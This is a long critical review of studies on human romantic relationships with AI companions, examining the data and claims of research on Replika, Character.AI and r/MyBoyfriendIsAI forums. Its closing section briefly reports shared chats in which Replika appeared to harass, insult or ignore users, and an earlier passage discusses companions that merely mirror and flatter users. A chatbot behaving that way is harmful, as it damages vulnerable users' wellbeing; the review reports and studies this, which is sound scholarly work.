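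Following a single forum avoids much of this problem because a new product with its own forums cannot enter the data halfway through, though new members can still change the forum's character. *Large Language Lovers* followed r/MyBoyfriendIsAI using an interrupted time series, which compares the level and slope of a trend before and after a known event, in this case a major model update.

The number of affectionate posts may have risen even as their share fell, because the collection grew from 7 posts in 2017 to a peak of 948 in 2024. If 15% of posts were affectionate in a year with 200 disclosures and 5% were in 2024, the count would have risen from 30 to 47. More people would have been declaring love in public, alongside many more who were asking for help.

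It is also unclear whether there was an early period when users mainly discussed intimacy. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) examined Replika forums from March 2017 to the start of 2021, before large language models were in wide use. From about 158,000 posts and comments, the researchers kept 14,081 that contained a term for a fault, such as "scripted" or "forgot", or a term for intimacy, such as "in love with". Of these, 7,032 contained a term for intimacy and 976 contained both kinds of term, so about 8,000 contained a term for a fault. The word list is crude, since it counts "I love" whether the object is a companion or a new outfit, and the researchers had not yet checked its accuracy against human readers. Still, faults were at least as common a subject as love in the years that Chang and colleagues associate with the novelty of romance.

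Vidler and Middleweek also describe a similar crisis before the one in 2023. In December 2020, an update wiped much of what companions had learned about their users. The number of posts tripled in the following weeks, and people described the loss in terms close to bereavement. The data end on 1 January 2021, so they cover at most a month of reaction. Even this short record shows grief over an update near the start of the seven years that Chang and colleagues compared.

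The study closest to Chang and colleagues' is Tunca's *Tracing the evolving discourse of sexual technology* (2025), which analysed 68,318 comments from r/Replika, r/Lovense and r/sextech. Lovense makes app-controlled sex toys. According to Chang and colleagues, Tunca found that discussion shifted from emotional curiosity in the early years to ethical and safety concerns later. This seems to support their own findings, and because Tunca fixed the three forums in advance, a newer forum like r/CharacterAI could not have caused the shift.

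Both studies draw on Replika's main forum, so they are not fully independent. They also measure different things. Tunca used general comments about sexual technology from people who may not have had an AI partner, and a comment about the security of a connected toy would count towards the rise in safety concerns. In *Technically Love*, the share of posts about risky bots fell. Both studies found that enthusiasm gave way to worry, but it is not clear that people were worried about the same things.

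About 97% of the users in Chang and colleagues' data posted in only one subreddit, and most posted only once, so the data cannot show whether anyone's feelings cooled. The researchers say they measured a shift in the mix of topics, not a psychological change in individuals. The safest conclusion is that company rules took up a growing share of disclosures on the Replika and Character.AI forums they collected. Claiming that intimacy also receded would require the same trend within each forum.

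### Notice, memory and moderation

The design proposals in *Technically Love* draw more on users' complaints than on the trends. Companies already publish safety policies, yet posters often could not tell whether a new rule, a new model or a fault had changed their companion. "Was the filter reinforced this month?" one asked. Chang and colleagues want companies to announce in plain terms any updates that affect intimacy, explain them inside the app and phase in restrictions so that a partner's behaviour does not change overnight. They do not ask for looser moderation, and they accept that a wholly unmoderated companion would be dangerous. Vidler and Middleweek argue that companies should be required to consult users, give notice and offer support during the transition when they alter important features of a relationship.

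The posts give companies good reason to explain changes, which takes little effort and answers the question users were asking. They are weaker evidence for announcing changes in advance or phasing them in, because they show distress after unexplained changes and offer no comparison with announced ones. Advance warning might let people prepare, or it might give them weeks of dread. Phasing in a restriction meant to protect someone also delays that protection. For example, if Luka had phased in its 2023 filter for the sake of adult users, minors might have been able to reach sexual content for longer.

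The hardest choice is how much a companion should remember. Forgotten anniversaries and erased histories were among users' most common complaints, and a companion that remembered more would seem more like the same partner from day to day. But Chang and colleagues warn that better memory could also deepen attachment, encourage people to rely on the companion to manage their emotions, and make losing it more painful. They base this warning partly on earlier research, because the posts they studied cannot show what better memory would do. They suggest controls that users can adjust, different levels of memory, and a clear distinction between passing conversation and what the companion stores long term, rather than as much memory as possible.

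One sample post supports adjustable controls better than the general argument does. The user who wrote it had started using Replika about six months before their marriage ended, and the companion still asked every day how the ex-wife was, whatever the user told it. The user needed a way to correct that one fact rather than a companion with more or less memory.

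## The r/MyBoyfriendIsAI community

Chang and colleagues' collection left out r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with an AI partner on any platform. Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT analysed 1,506 of its top-ranked posts in 2025 and reported far more benefit than harm. Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, followed about 3,000 of its most active members across the rest of Reddit. The happy posts are probably sincere, but several of the MIT paper's main percentages mean less than they seem to. The forum's rules and votes also both favour people who are committed to their AI partner.

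### Membership and rules

The MIT researchers say the forum began in December 2024. Coppolillo and Ferrara say August 2024, and the blogger metmerthe (2025) gives the exact day, 1 August, in *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI*. The earlier date is more likely, because the MIT team retrieved only top-ranked posts and may have mistaken the oldest of those for the forum's first post.

The forum stayed small for months. Information Age's *Genuine connection Chris says AI wife improved his life* reports that it grew from 1,000 members in April 2025 to over 5,300 in July. Around the forum's first anniversary, metmerthe put membership at 15,000, and the MIT paper gives more than 27,000. Part of that rise coincided with OpenAI replacing GPT-4o, the model behind many members' partners, in August 2025. By 2026 the forum had more than 75,000 members, according to *Large Language Lovers*.

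These totals don't measure how many people have AI partners, because anyone curious can join a subreddit and most members seldom write. Coppolillo and Ferrara describe a forum with over 30,000 followers but found only about 3,000 people who had posted or commented more than five times.

The forum calls itself "a restricted community", which on Reddit means anyone can read it but only approved users can post. Moderators also lock many threads so that only vetted members can comment, according to the Institute for Family Studies article *How I found some empathy for the AI boyfriend community*, whose author applied unsuccessfully for approval. The forum admits only adults and bans AI partners depicted as minors. Members must put warnings on sensitive material, keep politics out, and report hostile comments instead of answering them.

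Another rule bans debate about whether AI is sentient, which moderators say "tends to derail what the community is about". The argument has continued despite the rule. *Mine Is Really Alive* (Shapiro, 2025) describes a group that splintered more than once, amid death threats and accusations of mental illness, and says that others find it unacceptable when people call their AI lovers "real". Some members seem to discuss the subject elsewhere, since r/ArtificialSentience is one of the nine other subreddits where the active members in Coppolillo and Ferrara's study post most.

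Members must write at least 95% of each post themselves, except in designated threads. Without this rule, researchers would struggle to tell whether they were measuring members' feelings or chatbot output. Some chatbot text probably still gets through. One newcomer wrote a short greeting and then let the companion, Rodrick, "introduce himself".

### How the MIT team sorted the posts

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used software to group posts with similar meanings. They tried every number of groups from 3 to 20 and chose six, because adding more made little difference to how similar the posts in each group were. They then used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to draft a title and summary for each group from sample posts, and checked the results.

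| Group | Share of posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Couple photos and other images | 19.85% | AI-generated portraits, anniversary pictures |
| Relationships with ChatGPT | 18.33% | Advice on keeping a partner's personality steady |
| Dating, romance and intimacy | 17.00% | Falling in love, proposals, telling the family |
| Model updates and loss | 16.73% | Changed personalities, backups, grief |
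| Introductions | 16.47% | A partner's name and character, how the couple met |
| Community support | 11.62% | Relief at finding others, replies to critics |

The picture group may rank first partly because the moderators run weekly image threads and encourage members to reward one another with upvotes. The researchers also mislabel the shares they give for smaller topics within each group. They report that portraits made together with a companion account for 39.13% of "all discussions", but this must be a share of the picture group, because the shares for that group's four topics add up to 100%. Portraits are therefore about 8% of all posts.

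Unlike Chang and colleagues, the MIT team did not filter for disclosures of romance. As a result, many of the posts in its sample, such as tutorials and moderators' notices, contain no information about how the writer's life is going.

To measure what members reported, the researchers used Claude to label each post with 19 classifiers. Each classifier is a question with set answers, such as how the relationship began, which platform the writer used or what harm the writer suffered. Labels from a second model, GPT-5-nano, agreed only moderately with Claude's.

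The published agreement scores, both about 0.5, are averages, so the two models may have agreed much more often on whether a post mentions ChatGPT than on whether its author is losing touch with reality. The paper gives no separate figures for each question and reports no check of the labels against human readers. Errors matter most for rare answers. If Claude wrongly labeled one post in fifty as showing net harm, that would produce 30 false cases, and the study found only about 45 in all.

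One classifier looks particularly doubtful. Claude classified 42.2% of posts as treating the AI as human to a moderate or high degree, and only 1.9% as keeping a clear boundary between the two. Yet several members quoted in the paper write that their partner isn't "real" or is "just" code. One regularly questions a companion called Wren about the probabilities behind his replies, and says those talks have made the love stronger. People can know what a chatbot is and still write about it as a husband, which a single scale from tool to person can't represent.

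### How the relationships began

The press quickly picked up the finding that people fall in love with chatbots by accident. In *It’s surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, Williams quotes Constanze Albrecht, one of the MIT researchers: "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots."

In 10.2% of the posts, the writer described a relationship that began unintentionally, most often while they were using the chatbot for work or another practical task. In 6.5%, the writer had deliberately looked for a companion. The other 83.3% didn't explain how the relationship began. Deliberate searches account for 39% of the posts that did explain it, so the researchers exaggerate when they write that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally".

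The forum also attracts people whose AI relationships began by accident. Someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may drift into a romance, whereas someone who pays for Replika's romantic mode usually wants one from the start and can post in a Replika forum. Members also have a reason to describe their relationships as accidental. In their introductions, they stress that they weren't looking for love and aren't lonely, which pre-empts the stereotype that people with AI partners are desperate. Their stories may still be true. Vera, a 44-year-old woman interviewed for BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (2026), began by asking AI to calculate the calories in her dogs' food, and she and a customised version of Claude later declared their love for each other.

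ChatGPT's 36.7% share of posts also understates its use, because many writers named no platform. Of the 810 platform mentions Claude recorded, about 68% were of ChatGPT and 3% of Replika. The researchers suggest that members may value good conversation over romantic features, or that Replika's users gather elsewhere.

Coppolillo and Ferrara's data favour the second explanation. Among the other subreddits where active members posted, r/ReplikaLovers had the largest share of posts, 3.4%, just ahead of r/ChatGPT with 3.0%. A few prolific people could account for r/ReplikaLovers' share, but it suggests that some members have used Replika and talk about it in a dedicated forum, so the platform shares describe what people discuss on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI better than what they use.

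### Rings and weddings

Members borrow many customs from human couples. One announced an engagement after five months of dating a companion named Kasper, who had chosen the ring from photos of several the member found online. Another had a role-play wedding in ChatGPT, wore rings for two AI partners, Michael and Eric, and carried plush toys of the characters they were based on. One companion turned down a proposal, saying a relationship between a human and an AI could never work, but agreed after a courtship.

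Some of this is playful. One member was delighted by an anniversary picture in which the companion had two left arms and the lettering read "HAP-PHAY". Members can also be careful, as when one who loved a companion worried about forcing her into a relationship.

The paper doesn't report how common engagements or marriages are. Claude labeled the main need that the companion met in each post. Romance was the most common, at 23.3% of posts, followed by entertainment at 15.1%, while sexual or intimate connection accounted for 3.2%. The researchers take such figures as evidence against stereotypes about why people use AI companions. However, Coppolillo and Ferrara found that about a quarter of the subreddits in active members' histories were related to pornography, so members who want to write about sex may do it elsewhere.

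### Secrecy and mutual support

Many members hide the relationship, and those who reveal it get mixed reactions. One told two children about an AI boyfriend modelled on the rapper Drake. The older child stared, and the younger asked to join the couple's late-night studio sessions. The people closest to another member were distraught when told. Some human partners object, but one husband welcomed the AI relationship because he saw his spouse changing for the better. Claude classified 2.1% of posts as describing damage to relationships with family or friends. Members who keep the relationship secret don't face that risk, so the figure doesn't measure how relatives would react in general.

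Members of the forum sought validation in 28.5% of posts, offered support in 18.6% and argued for wider acceptance in 11.4%. Hostility elsewhere led some people to the forum. One found it through a hateful post on r/ChatGPT and was relieved to discover people in the same position. A stranger asked another member if they were insane for wanting to marry a robot. The member laughed about it with their companion and turned the insult into a celebratory picture.

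Members argue that mockery makes isolated people more isolated. Agnieszka Piotrowska, a psychologist, similarly told BBC Science Focus that insults could do more psychological damage than the companion itself. This is a professional opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits the posts in which members describe feeling ashamed and hiding their relationships.

Support from other members also makes it harder to tell how much AI companions help. Vera, who moved far from her family and friends, has made human friends on AI relationship forums, including Rob, who moderates one. If someone like her reports feeling less lonely, the other members may be part of the reason. A study of posts can't separate the effect of the companion from that of the forum, because everyone in it is interested in AI partners and uses a forum to discuss them.

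A supportive forum may also make doubts harder to voice. Only 1.9% of posts warned others about risks. One member, who used a companion to avoid harming themselves after people had abandoned them, wondered whether they had come to the forum for an echo chamber. They posted there anyway because people elsewhere judged them before listening.

### Benefits and harms

When Claude was used to classify the posts, the benefit that appeared most often was reduced loneliness (12.2% of posts). Others were constant availability (11.9%), a safe place to express feelings (9.9%), better mental health (6.2%) and help through a crisis (4.2%). One member said a companion had helped them cut down on alcohol. Another, who has borderline personality disorder, said that talking to people was exhausting, but that talking to the companion was restful and left them with more energy for human friends.

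Emotional dependence was the most common harm, at 9.5%, followed by confusion about what is real (4.6%) and avoidance of human relationships (4.3%). Writers suspected companies of emotional manipulation in 2.3% of posts and mentioned suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

Of all 1,506 posts, 25.4% reported a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% a clear net harm. However, Claude could classify the overall effect in only 30.7% of posts, or about 460. The table shows the results as percentages of those posts alone. It also shows effects on human relationships as percentages of the posts that addressed them, which were only 9.1% of the total.

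| Reported effect | Share of all posts | Share of posts Claude could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Life overall: clear net benefit | 25.4% | 83% |
| Life overall: mixed | 2.4% | 8% |
| Life overall: clear net harm | 3.0% | 10% |
| Human relationships: improved | 3.1% | 34% |
| Human relationships: neutral or mixed | 4.0% | 44% |
| Human relationships: damaged | 2.0% | 22% |

Benefit still outnumbers harm by more than eight to one, but the recalculated harm figure of 10% is much less reassuring than 3.0%. Reading 3.0% as the proportion of members harmed treats more than a thousand posts that don't describe an overall effect as evidence of safety. The 10% figure isn't a rate for members either, because it covers only those who wrote about the overall effect and whose posts ranked high.

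Posts described less positive effects on human relationships than on life in general, with reports of improvement outnumbering reports of damage by only about three to two. The comparison is rough because only about 137 posts addressed the question. Some of the damage came from relatives' disapproval, and might shrink if having an AI partner were less stigmatised.

In their overview, the researchers write that 71.0% "report no negative effects". They later describe the same posts more accurately as mentioning no harm, since a member who shares an anniversary picture hasn't reported that the relationship is harmless. The researchers count 90.0% of posts as relevant to this question, which implies that about 19% mentioned at least one harm and that about half of those mentioned dependence.

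The figure of 72.1% single has the same weakness, because it includes posts that don't mention a human partner. Only 6.0% of posts received a different label, including 4.1% from people whose human partner knew about the AI and 0.7% from people who kept it secret from their partner. The researchers nevertheless conclude that these technologies "primarily serve those without human relationships". Some users do have such relationships, including Vera, who is married and still loves her husband, but the posts can't show whether the conclusion is true.

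The researchers also write that risks "concentrate among vulnerable populations", but they had no demographic data and didn't compare vulnerable members with others. Their quotes from people in severe distress are good evidence that such people use the forum and rely on their companions, but not that a companion is more dangerous for them than for anyone else.

The length of the relationships is also uncertain. The researchers write that "the majority of users (29.9%)" had been in a relationship for more than six months, but this is a majority (about 68%) only of the 44% of posts in which Claude could identify a stage. Those posts may also overrepresent long relationships, since someone celebrating one is likely to mention its length, while someone who gave up after a fortnight may never post.

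### Why the forum favours committed members

Coppolillo and Ferrara collected just over 5,000 posts from the forum up to September 2025, so the MIT team's 1,506 were probably about a third of what members had posted by August. A hypothetical example shows how much selection by votes could matter. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 posts describe harm, and that 12% of these rank high enough to enter the sample, compared with 32% of the others. The sample would then contain 60 posts describing harm and 1,440 others, so harm would appear in 4% of the sample but 10% of the forum's posts.

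Nobody has measured whether members vote this way, but the rules make it plausible. Restricted posting keeps out people who come to mock and most people who would argue that an AI partner is a bad idea. Someone who comes to regret the relationship also has little reason to stay and vote.

Sad posts can still be popular, since a sixth of the sample concerned model updates and loss. Posts mourning a changed companion confirm that the bond mattered, whereas a post saying the bond always felt empty challenges other members' relationships. The forum doesn't exclude disillusioned posts, as the paper quotes a member who felt ashamed and was unhappy about being unable to hug the partner. But it probably favours commitment to the relationship more than happiness with it.

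The sample probably also leans towards the summer of 2025, because the forum had about a thousand members who could vote for a post in April and many times more by late August. The results may therefore reflect the weeks around GPT-4o's replacement, when many newcomers arrived, more than the forum's quieter first year.

### Where active members go on Reddit

Unlike the MIT team, Coppolillo and Ferrara studied what members do outside the forum. They collected the forum's posts and about 70,000 comments, kept the people with more than five contributions, and downloaded everything those people had posted on Reddit since January 2023, which came to more than 67,000 posts. They then drew a network of 2,048 subreddits, with an arrow from one subreddit to another if any member started posting in the first before the second.

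Software sorted the subreddits into four themes of similar size: AI companionship (29.2%), pornography (25.6%), general discussion (22.8%) and gaming (22.4%). The labels are crude. For example, the researchers list r/mbti, a forum about a personality test, as gaming, and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where people share ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, as hateful.

The researchers call the sequences of subreddits "pathways", but the order doesn't show that one forum led anyone to another. Their records begin 19 months before r/MyBoyfriendIsAI existed, so any subreddit a member used in that time automatically comes before it. The counts also aren't numbers of people. The researchers report 21,434 steps from r/AIGirlfriend to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, but they studied only about 3,000 members, each of whom could make a first post in a forum only once.

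The researchers were most surprised to find that about 63% of the active members were women. Reddit doesn't record gender, so they used a program that estimates it from writing style, and they caution that it detects how people present themselves in language rather than who they are. They compared the program's results for subreddits with an existing dataset, and the two agreed on 67% of them. This is weak support, because random guessing between two labels would match about half the time. They also had no stated genders from members to check the 63% against.

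*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) concludes that users of AI-companion subreddits are disproportionately young men. The two studies may disagree because both inferred gender indirectly and because they examined different forums. A forum named after a boyfriend will naturally attract women and gay men, even though r/MyBoyfriendIsAI welcomes people with AI girlfriends. By contrast, the men Depounti and colleagues studied were posting about Replika girlfriends. Neither study can establish the overall gender balance of people in romantic relationships with AI.

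Coppolillo and Ferrara looked for hostility using Detoxify, a program that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. The average subreddit in the network scored 0.08. They also tracked members' scores on routes through r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Scores stayed low throughout 89% of the routes and were elevated before the forum in 7%, on it in 3% and after it in 2%. Most of the highest-scoring subreddits were sexual, so the program may partly have been detecting explicit words rather than cruelty.

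The researchers then picked out 16 subreddits about men or women, where 475 of the active members (15.8%) had posted. The two most popular were r/AskMenAdvice and r/AskMen, which are general advice forums, so posting in one of the 16 doesn't necessarily indicate an interest in gender politics. The researchers classed four as radical or extremist, including r/Feminism and r/MensRights. At most 144 members (just under 5%) had posted in those four, a total that assumes nobody posted in more than one.

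Members who used the 16 gender-oriented subreddits scored as more toxic than a random sample of other members, and men generally scored higher than women. Coppolillo and Ferrara suggest that such forums may act as "toxicity amplifiers". However, these members also scored higher on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and in the rest of their posting histories, so it could equally be that more combative people choose these forums. Showing amplification would require comparing each person's posts before and after joining.

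The r/MyBoyfriendIsAI members studied wrote less toxically there than anywhere else. The forum's rules, its moderators or the subject may explain the difference. A researcher who read only their posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would underestimate how toxic the same people are online.

### The ethics of studying the forum

The MIT researchers followed the American Psychological Association's guidelines for internet research. They argue that usernames protect people's identities and that public subreddits "carry no privacy expectations", but concede that users may not anticipate academic study. They aimed to reduce stigma rather than treat members as ill.

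This defence is weaker for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI than for a forum about cars. Its members often hide the relationship from their families, and its moderators decide who may post. A pseudonym gives limited protection once a researcher quotes a post word for word, because anyone can search for the quote and find the person's username and other posts. The MIT paper quotes members at length on a psychiatric diagnosis and a suicide attempt, often with the companion's name, and reproduces a whole post about telling two children. The team also planned to publish the dataset in anonymised form.

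Coppolillo and Ferrara used usernames to link people's posts about AI partners to their posts in forums about pornography, religion and mental health. They also guessed people's gender. They published only totals, which protects members better than quoting them would, but compiling such histories is more intrusive than reading one forum. The paper has no ethics section, although it recommends that platforms identify "at-risk users".

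The moderators have objected to outsiders who approach members without permission. In a statement that the MIT researchers quote, they wrote that "unapproved, behind-the-scenes outreach undermines the safety we've built". The quoted passage doesn't identify who had contacted members. The MIT team downloaded public posts, which is not the outreach the moderators complained of. But the moderators would probably also want to hear about a study of the whole forum, and the paper doesn't mention consulting them.

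Consent is difficult to arrange in this community. Asking hundreds of members for permission would mean sending the kind of private messages that the moderators dislike, and members who agreed would probably be the most confident ones. Researchers could approach the moderators first and then invite volunteers openly. They could also paraphrase posts, though this would make their interpretation harder to check, as with the composite quotations in Depounti and colleagues' study. BBC Science Focus used a false name for Vera, who had agreed to take part. When members haven't agreed, paraphrase is the safer default for posts about health, sex and family, and researchers can quote directly in the few places where the exact words matter.

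## The emotions people express about their AI partners

People can write sadly about an AI partner they believe has improved their lives, so counts of benefits and harms don't show what people feel. Fabes measured feeling directly in *Me and My Bot*. Among the posts about AI romance that expressed any emotion, about half were purely positive, and the rest contained at least some unhappiness. Fabes argues that posters are unlikely to be pretending to be happy, because their feelings are mixed. He also argues that sex is a minor subject on the forums. Both arguments depend heavily on how he found and labelled the posts.

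### Collecting and coding the posts

In July 2026 Fabes searched archived posts from forums for Replika, Nomi, Kindroid, Character.AI, Chai and Paradot, from a general chatbot forum, and from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI combined with a small sister forum. The 21 search terms covered attachment ("soulmate"), relationships ("bond with"), emotional impact ("made me feel") and personal growth ("calls me out").

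The three language models that coded the 5,504 posts agreed only moderately. All three gave the same answer on emotional valence for 55% of posts, and two of the three agreed on another 40%. For the remaining 5%, Fabes used the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Fabes checked the models' codes against his own and found an 87% match. He had deliberately chosen many posts on which the models had disagreed, so the match might have been higher on ordinary posts. But he had developed the coding scheme himself, and a second reader might have interpreted the posts differently. After the check, he revised the instructions to resolve disagreements, and he reports no further blind check.

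### Whose relationship a post is about

The models classed 2,500 posts (45%) as being about the poster's own relationship with a bot. The other 3,004 were about someone else's bot or bots in general.

The 45% figure is probably too high for the forums as a whole. People who write "my Replika" or "can't live without" are more likely to be describing their own companion than people who ask about a refund are. Fabes's limit of 100 posts per term in each forum adds to this bias, because a rare word like "soulmate" could account for as many posts as a common phrase like "feels like". He also dropped 1,736 posts from the official Replika and JanitorAI forums. If none of those concerned the poster's own bot, including them would have lowered the share to 35%.

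This bias strengthens Fabes's conclusion that these forums do not consist mainly of love stories. The search was designed to find attachment, yet most of the posts it found were about other subjects. Only 970 posts were mainly about the poster's own relationship, and 445 of those, or 8% of the whole sample, were about romance.

### Happy, unhappy and mixed posts

| Posts | Number | Positive | Mixed | Negative | No emotion |
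|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in general | 3,004 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 85.5% |
| Poster's own bot, all topics | 2,500 | 33.0% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 33.2% |
| Own bot, mainly companionship | 452 | 37.4% | 30.5% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| Own bot, mainly romance | 445 | 38.2% | 22.9% | 13.9% | 24.9% |
| Own bot, mainly sexual | 73 | 27.4% | 12.3% | 23.3% | 37.0% |

People rarely expressed emotion when they wrote about bots in general, but two thirds of posts about the poster's own bot expressed some. Fabes concludes that a topic model alone would miss this, since posts about a software fault and posts about heartbreak can share many words. The coding rules probably widen the gap between the two kinds of post, however, because the models counted only posters' own feelings, which people have more occasion to express when writing about their own bot.

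The next table leaves out the posts with no emotion and recalculates the shares.

| Posts that expressed emotion | Number | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in general | 436 | 36.9% | 5.5% | 57.6% |
| Poster's own bot, all topics | 1,671 | 49.3% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Own bot, mainly companionship | 407 | 41.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% |
| Own bot, mainly romance | 334 | 50.9% | 30.5% | 18.6% |
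| Own bot, mainly sexual | 46 | 43.5% | 19.6% | 37.0% |

Fabes writes that positive feeling was the most common emotion both in posts about bots in general and in posts about people's own bots. But in his figures for bots in general, negative posts outnumbered positive ones, 251 to 161.

Among the romance posts, 170 were purely positive and 62 were purely negative, a ratio of about 2.7 to one. In the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, reports of net benefit outnumbered reports of net harm by a much larger ratio, eight to one, but those reports concerned effects on a person's life rather than feelings. Another 102 romance posts were mixed, so 272 expressed some positive feeling and 164 expressed some negative feeling. Fabes is right that the posts are not mainly about distress, but unhappiness is common in them.

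Companionship posts were about as likely as romance posts to express purely positive emotions, but they more often expressed mixed or negative emotions and less often expressed none. Fabes suggests that people in unhappy AI romances may not post, that people tend to tell romantic stories positively in public, or that the two kinds of relationship feel different. The definitions of the categories may be a simpler explanation. Companionship includes emotional support, and people who describe being comforted usually also describe what was wrong, whereas a romance post can announce an anniversary without mentioning any feelings.

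Some posts about unhappy romances were probably counted under another topic, because each post had only one main topic. A category called continuity covered memory loss, changes in personality and moves to another platform. A post by someone whose AI husband no longer remembered the wedding could easily have been counted there. Among posts about the poster's own bot, continuity had 128 negative posts, twice as many as romance. The 13.9% figure therefore probably understates how often people write unhappily about an AI romance.

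Only 73 posts were sexual, too few to compare with confidence. Chance alone could shift their percentages by about ten points in either direction.

### Sincere or performed happiness

Happy posts by people with AI partners could partly be arguments against critics. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) was called psychotic after posting, received death threats and deleted the post within two hours. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), online communities give users a shared way of describing the relationship that helps them resist stigma. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, compared preferring AI to men with "choosing filet mignon over a wrinkled gas station hotdog". Posts and comments about outsiders on that forum were more negative, intense and assertive than its average, according to *Large Language Lovers*.

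Fabes argues that posts expressing mixed feelings make this unlikely to be the main explanation. People who were defending their relationship or performing contentment would hide their doubts, because admitting them would concede the critics' point, and they would have most reason to do so when writing about the relationship itself. Yet mixed feelings rose from 0.8% of posts about bots in general to 15.8% of posts about the poster's own bot and 25.7% of those mainly about the relationship. Fabes describes the overall rise as thirtyfold.

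Much of that increase reflects how rarely people express any emotion about bots in general. Among posts that did express emotion, the mixed share still rose nearly sixfold, from 5.5% to 31.6%. Post length doesn't seem to explain this rise. Longer posts have more room for both positive and negative feelings, but Fabes found that topic predicted valence even after he adjusted for length.

A more serious problem is that a mixed post need not express any doubt about the relationship. The models used this label when posters expressed both positive and negative emotion about their own state, whatever the cause. An invented example shows the difficulty:

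> I was miserable for a year after the divorce. Then I met Tomas, and now I look forward to coming home.

This post would probably count as mixed, but it recommends the AI partner without reservation. Someone performing happiness would have good reason to write it, because the earlier misery makes the partner look better. To test his argument, Fabes would need to separate unhappiness about the relationship from unhappiness that the relationship relieved.

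Admitting a doubt can also be a good defence. A poster who begins "I know he isn't real, but" has answered the obvious objection before anyone raises it. One of Fabes's 21 search terms, "I know not real but", targeted this kind of statement, so the search may have favoured posts with mixed feelings.

Interviews provide better evidence than forum posts that the mixed feelings are sincere, because participants have no fellow posters to please. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had had an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25. Most thought the relationship had been good for them overall, but many also described shame. One had read comments saying that people turn to AI because nobody loves them, and had begun to wonder whether the relationship was all right. Another, who had been with her companion for more than a year, felt a sense of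 loss when she travelled because "he cannot truly be part of the way I experience the world". An interviewer is still an audience, though, and the researchers recruited some participants because they had already disclosed their relationships publicly.

Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) also worried that their attachment was shameful or unhealthy, which the study links to stereotypes and to the lack of accepted norms for such relationships. *My Dataset of Love* (2025), by contrast, found no evidence of stigma. Its interviewees shared their AI romances enthusiastically on social media. People comfortable doing that are probably the least likely to feel ashamed, so the finding is weak evidence about those who keep quiet.

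The mixed posts show that these forums contain more than cheerful display. They can't show how much of the happiness is performed, and a sincere post may still be written with critics in mind. If posters on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where members expect support, expressed fewer doubts about their partners than posters on product forums, that would suggest that the audience affects what people post. But Fabes reports only combined results for the eight communities. Private groups would be an even better comparison, because people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* tended to prefer them to Reddit for fear of harassment.

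### The rarity of posts about sex

Sexual content was the main subject of only 7.5% of the posts about relationships, while companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Fabes writes that this contradicts the popular idea that AI companions are mainly sexual outlets. He acknowledges that some forums ban explicit material and that users may censor themselves or prefer to discuss other things with strangers.

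The search terms probably lowered the figure as well, because none of the 21 was sexual. Chang and colleagues searched for words such as "erotic", "sexting" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and r/CharacterAI_NSFW was one of the five largest sources of their posts. Fabes's sample included no forum devoted to sexual content.

The rule of one topic per post could hide more posts about sex. A complaint about a sexual filter might be filed under company policy, which Fabes counted as technical. An erotic scene might count as storytelling, and a partner's lost desire as a change of personality. Complaints about filters and lost desire are common on Reddit. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, found that users were far more often frustrated by too little sexual behaviour from chatbots than bothered by too much.

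People also write about sexual use when they describe a bad habit rather than a partner. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found Reddit users describing chatbots as a source of pornography, including material they feared would be unacceptable offline. In a private interview, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said he would briefly tell his companion about his day and then ask to talk about sex. Chen and Hiniker analysed their participants' sexually explicit accounts but chose not to quote them word for word, so even interview studies may give readers a tamer picture than the researchers got.

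The posts support Fabes's narrower claim that sex is rarely their main subject, but they can't show how often sex is part of the relationships.

### Synthetic Resonance

Fabes based the study on his theory of how people can form meaningful relationships with an AI that feels nothing. He introduced the idea in *When AI Stops Feeling Like A Tool*, an essay he wrote with a companion bot called Mira Leavitt, and developed it in *Synthetic Resonance* (Fabes, 2026), also with help from an AI. The theory has three layers. In coupling, the user and the AI both contribute to a sustained exchange. In coherence, their exchanges become coordinated in timing, tone and structure. In attribution, the user explains this coordination by crediting the AI with understanding or empathy. According to the theory, the user's sense of connection is real, but it comes from the pattern of interaction, not from anything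 the AI feels. Fabes adds that people grow only if the AI challenges them enough to prompt change without driving them away. If it merely mirrors them, they feel deeply understood but gain little, which he calls hyper-resonant collapse.

The posts are consistent with this theory but don't test it. People write about their bots as though the relationship matters, as the theory predicts, but a theory that explained AI romance by loneliness, or by the habit of treating machines as people, would predict the same. The models labelled topics and feelings, not coupling, coherence or attribution. Happy posts also don't show whether a relationship is helping someone grow or has collapsed into flattery, because by Fabes's account both can feel good.

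In *Synthetic Resonance*, Fabes writes that one-off self-reports are generally not enough to test the theory. He calls for studies that follow the same users over many sessions, and for experiments that vary how much an AI disagrees with them. The theory predicts that people will benefit most from a moderate amount of challenge, which an experiment could disprove. Fabes searched the posts for "calls me out" and "challenges me", which could have given a first hint, but he doesn't report separately how the people who used those phrases felt.

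## Reports of dependence and of harmful chatbot behaviour

The mood of a post doesn't reliably show whether a user is being harmed, because someone can write lovingly about a companion they are unable to stop using. Several research teams have looked for harm in what users reported or what the chatbot wrote. They found convincing accounts of teenagers who tried and failed to quit Character.AI, and thousands of shared chats in which Replika appeared to harass, insult or ignore its users. The evidence that AI romance is addictive is much weaker, partly because the largest study counted seeking comfort as a sign of addiction.

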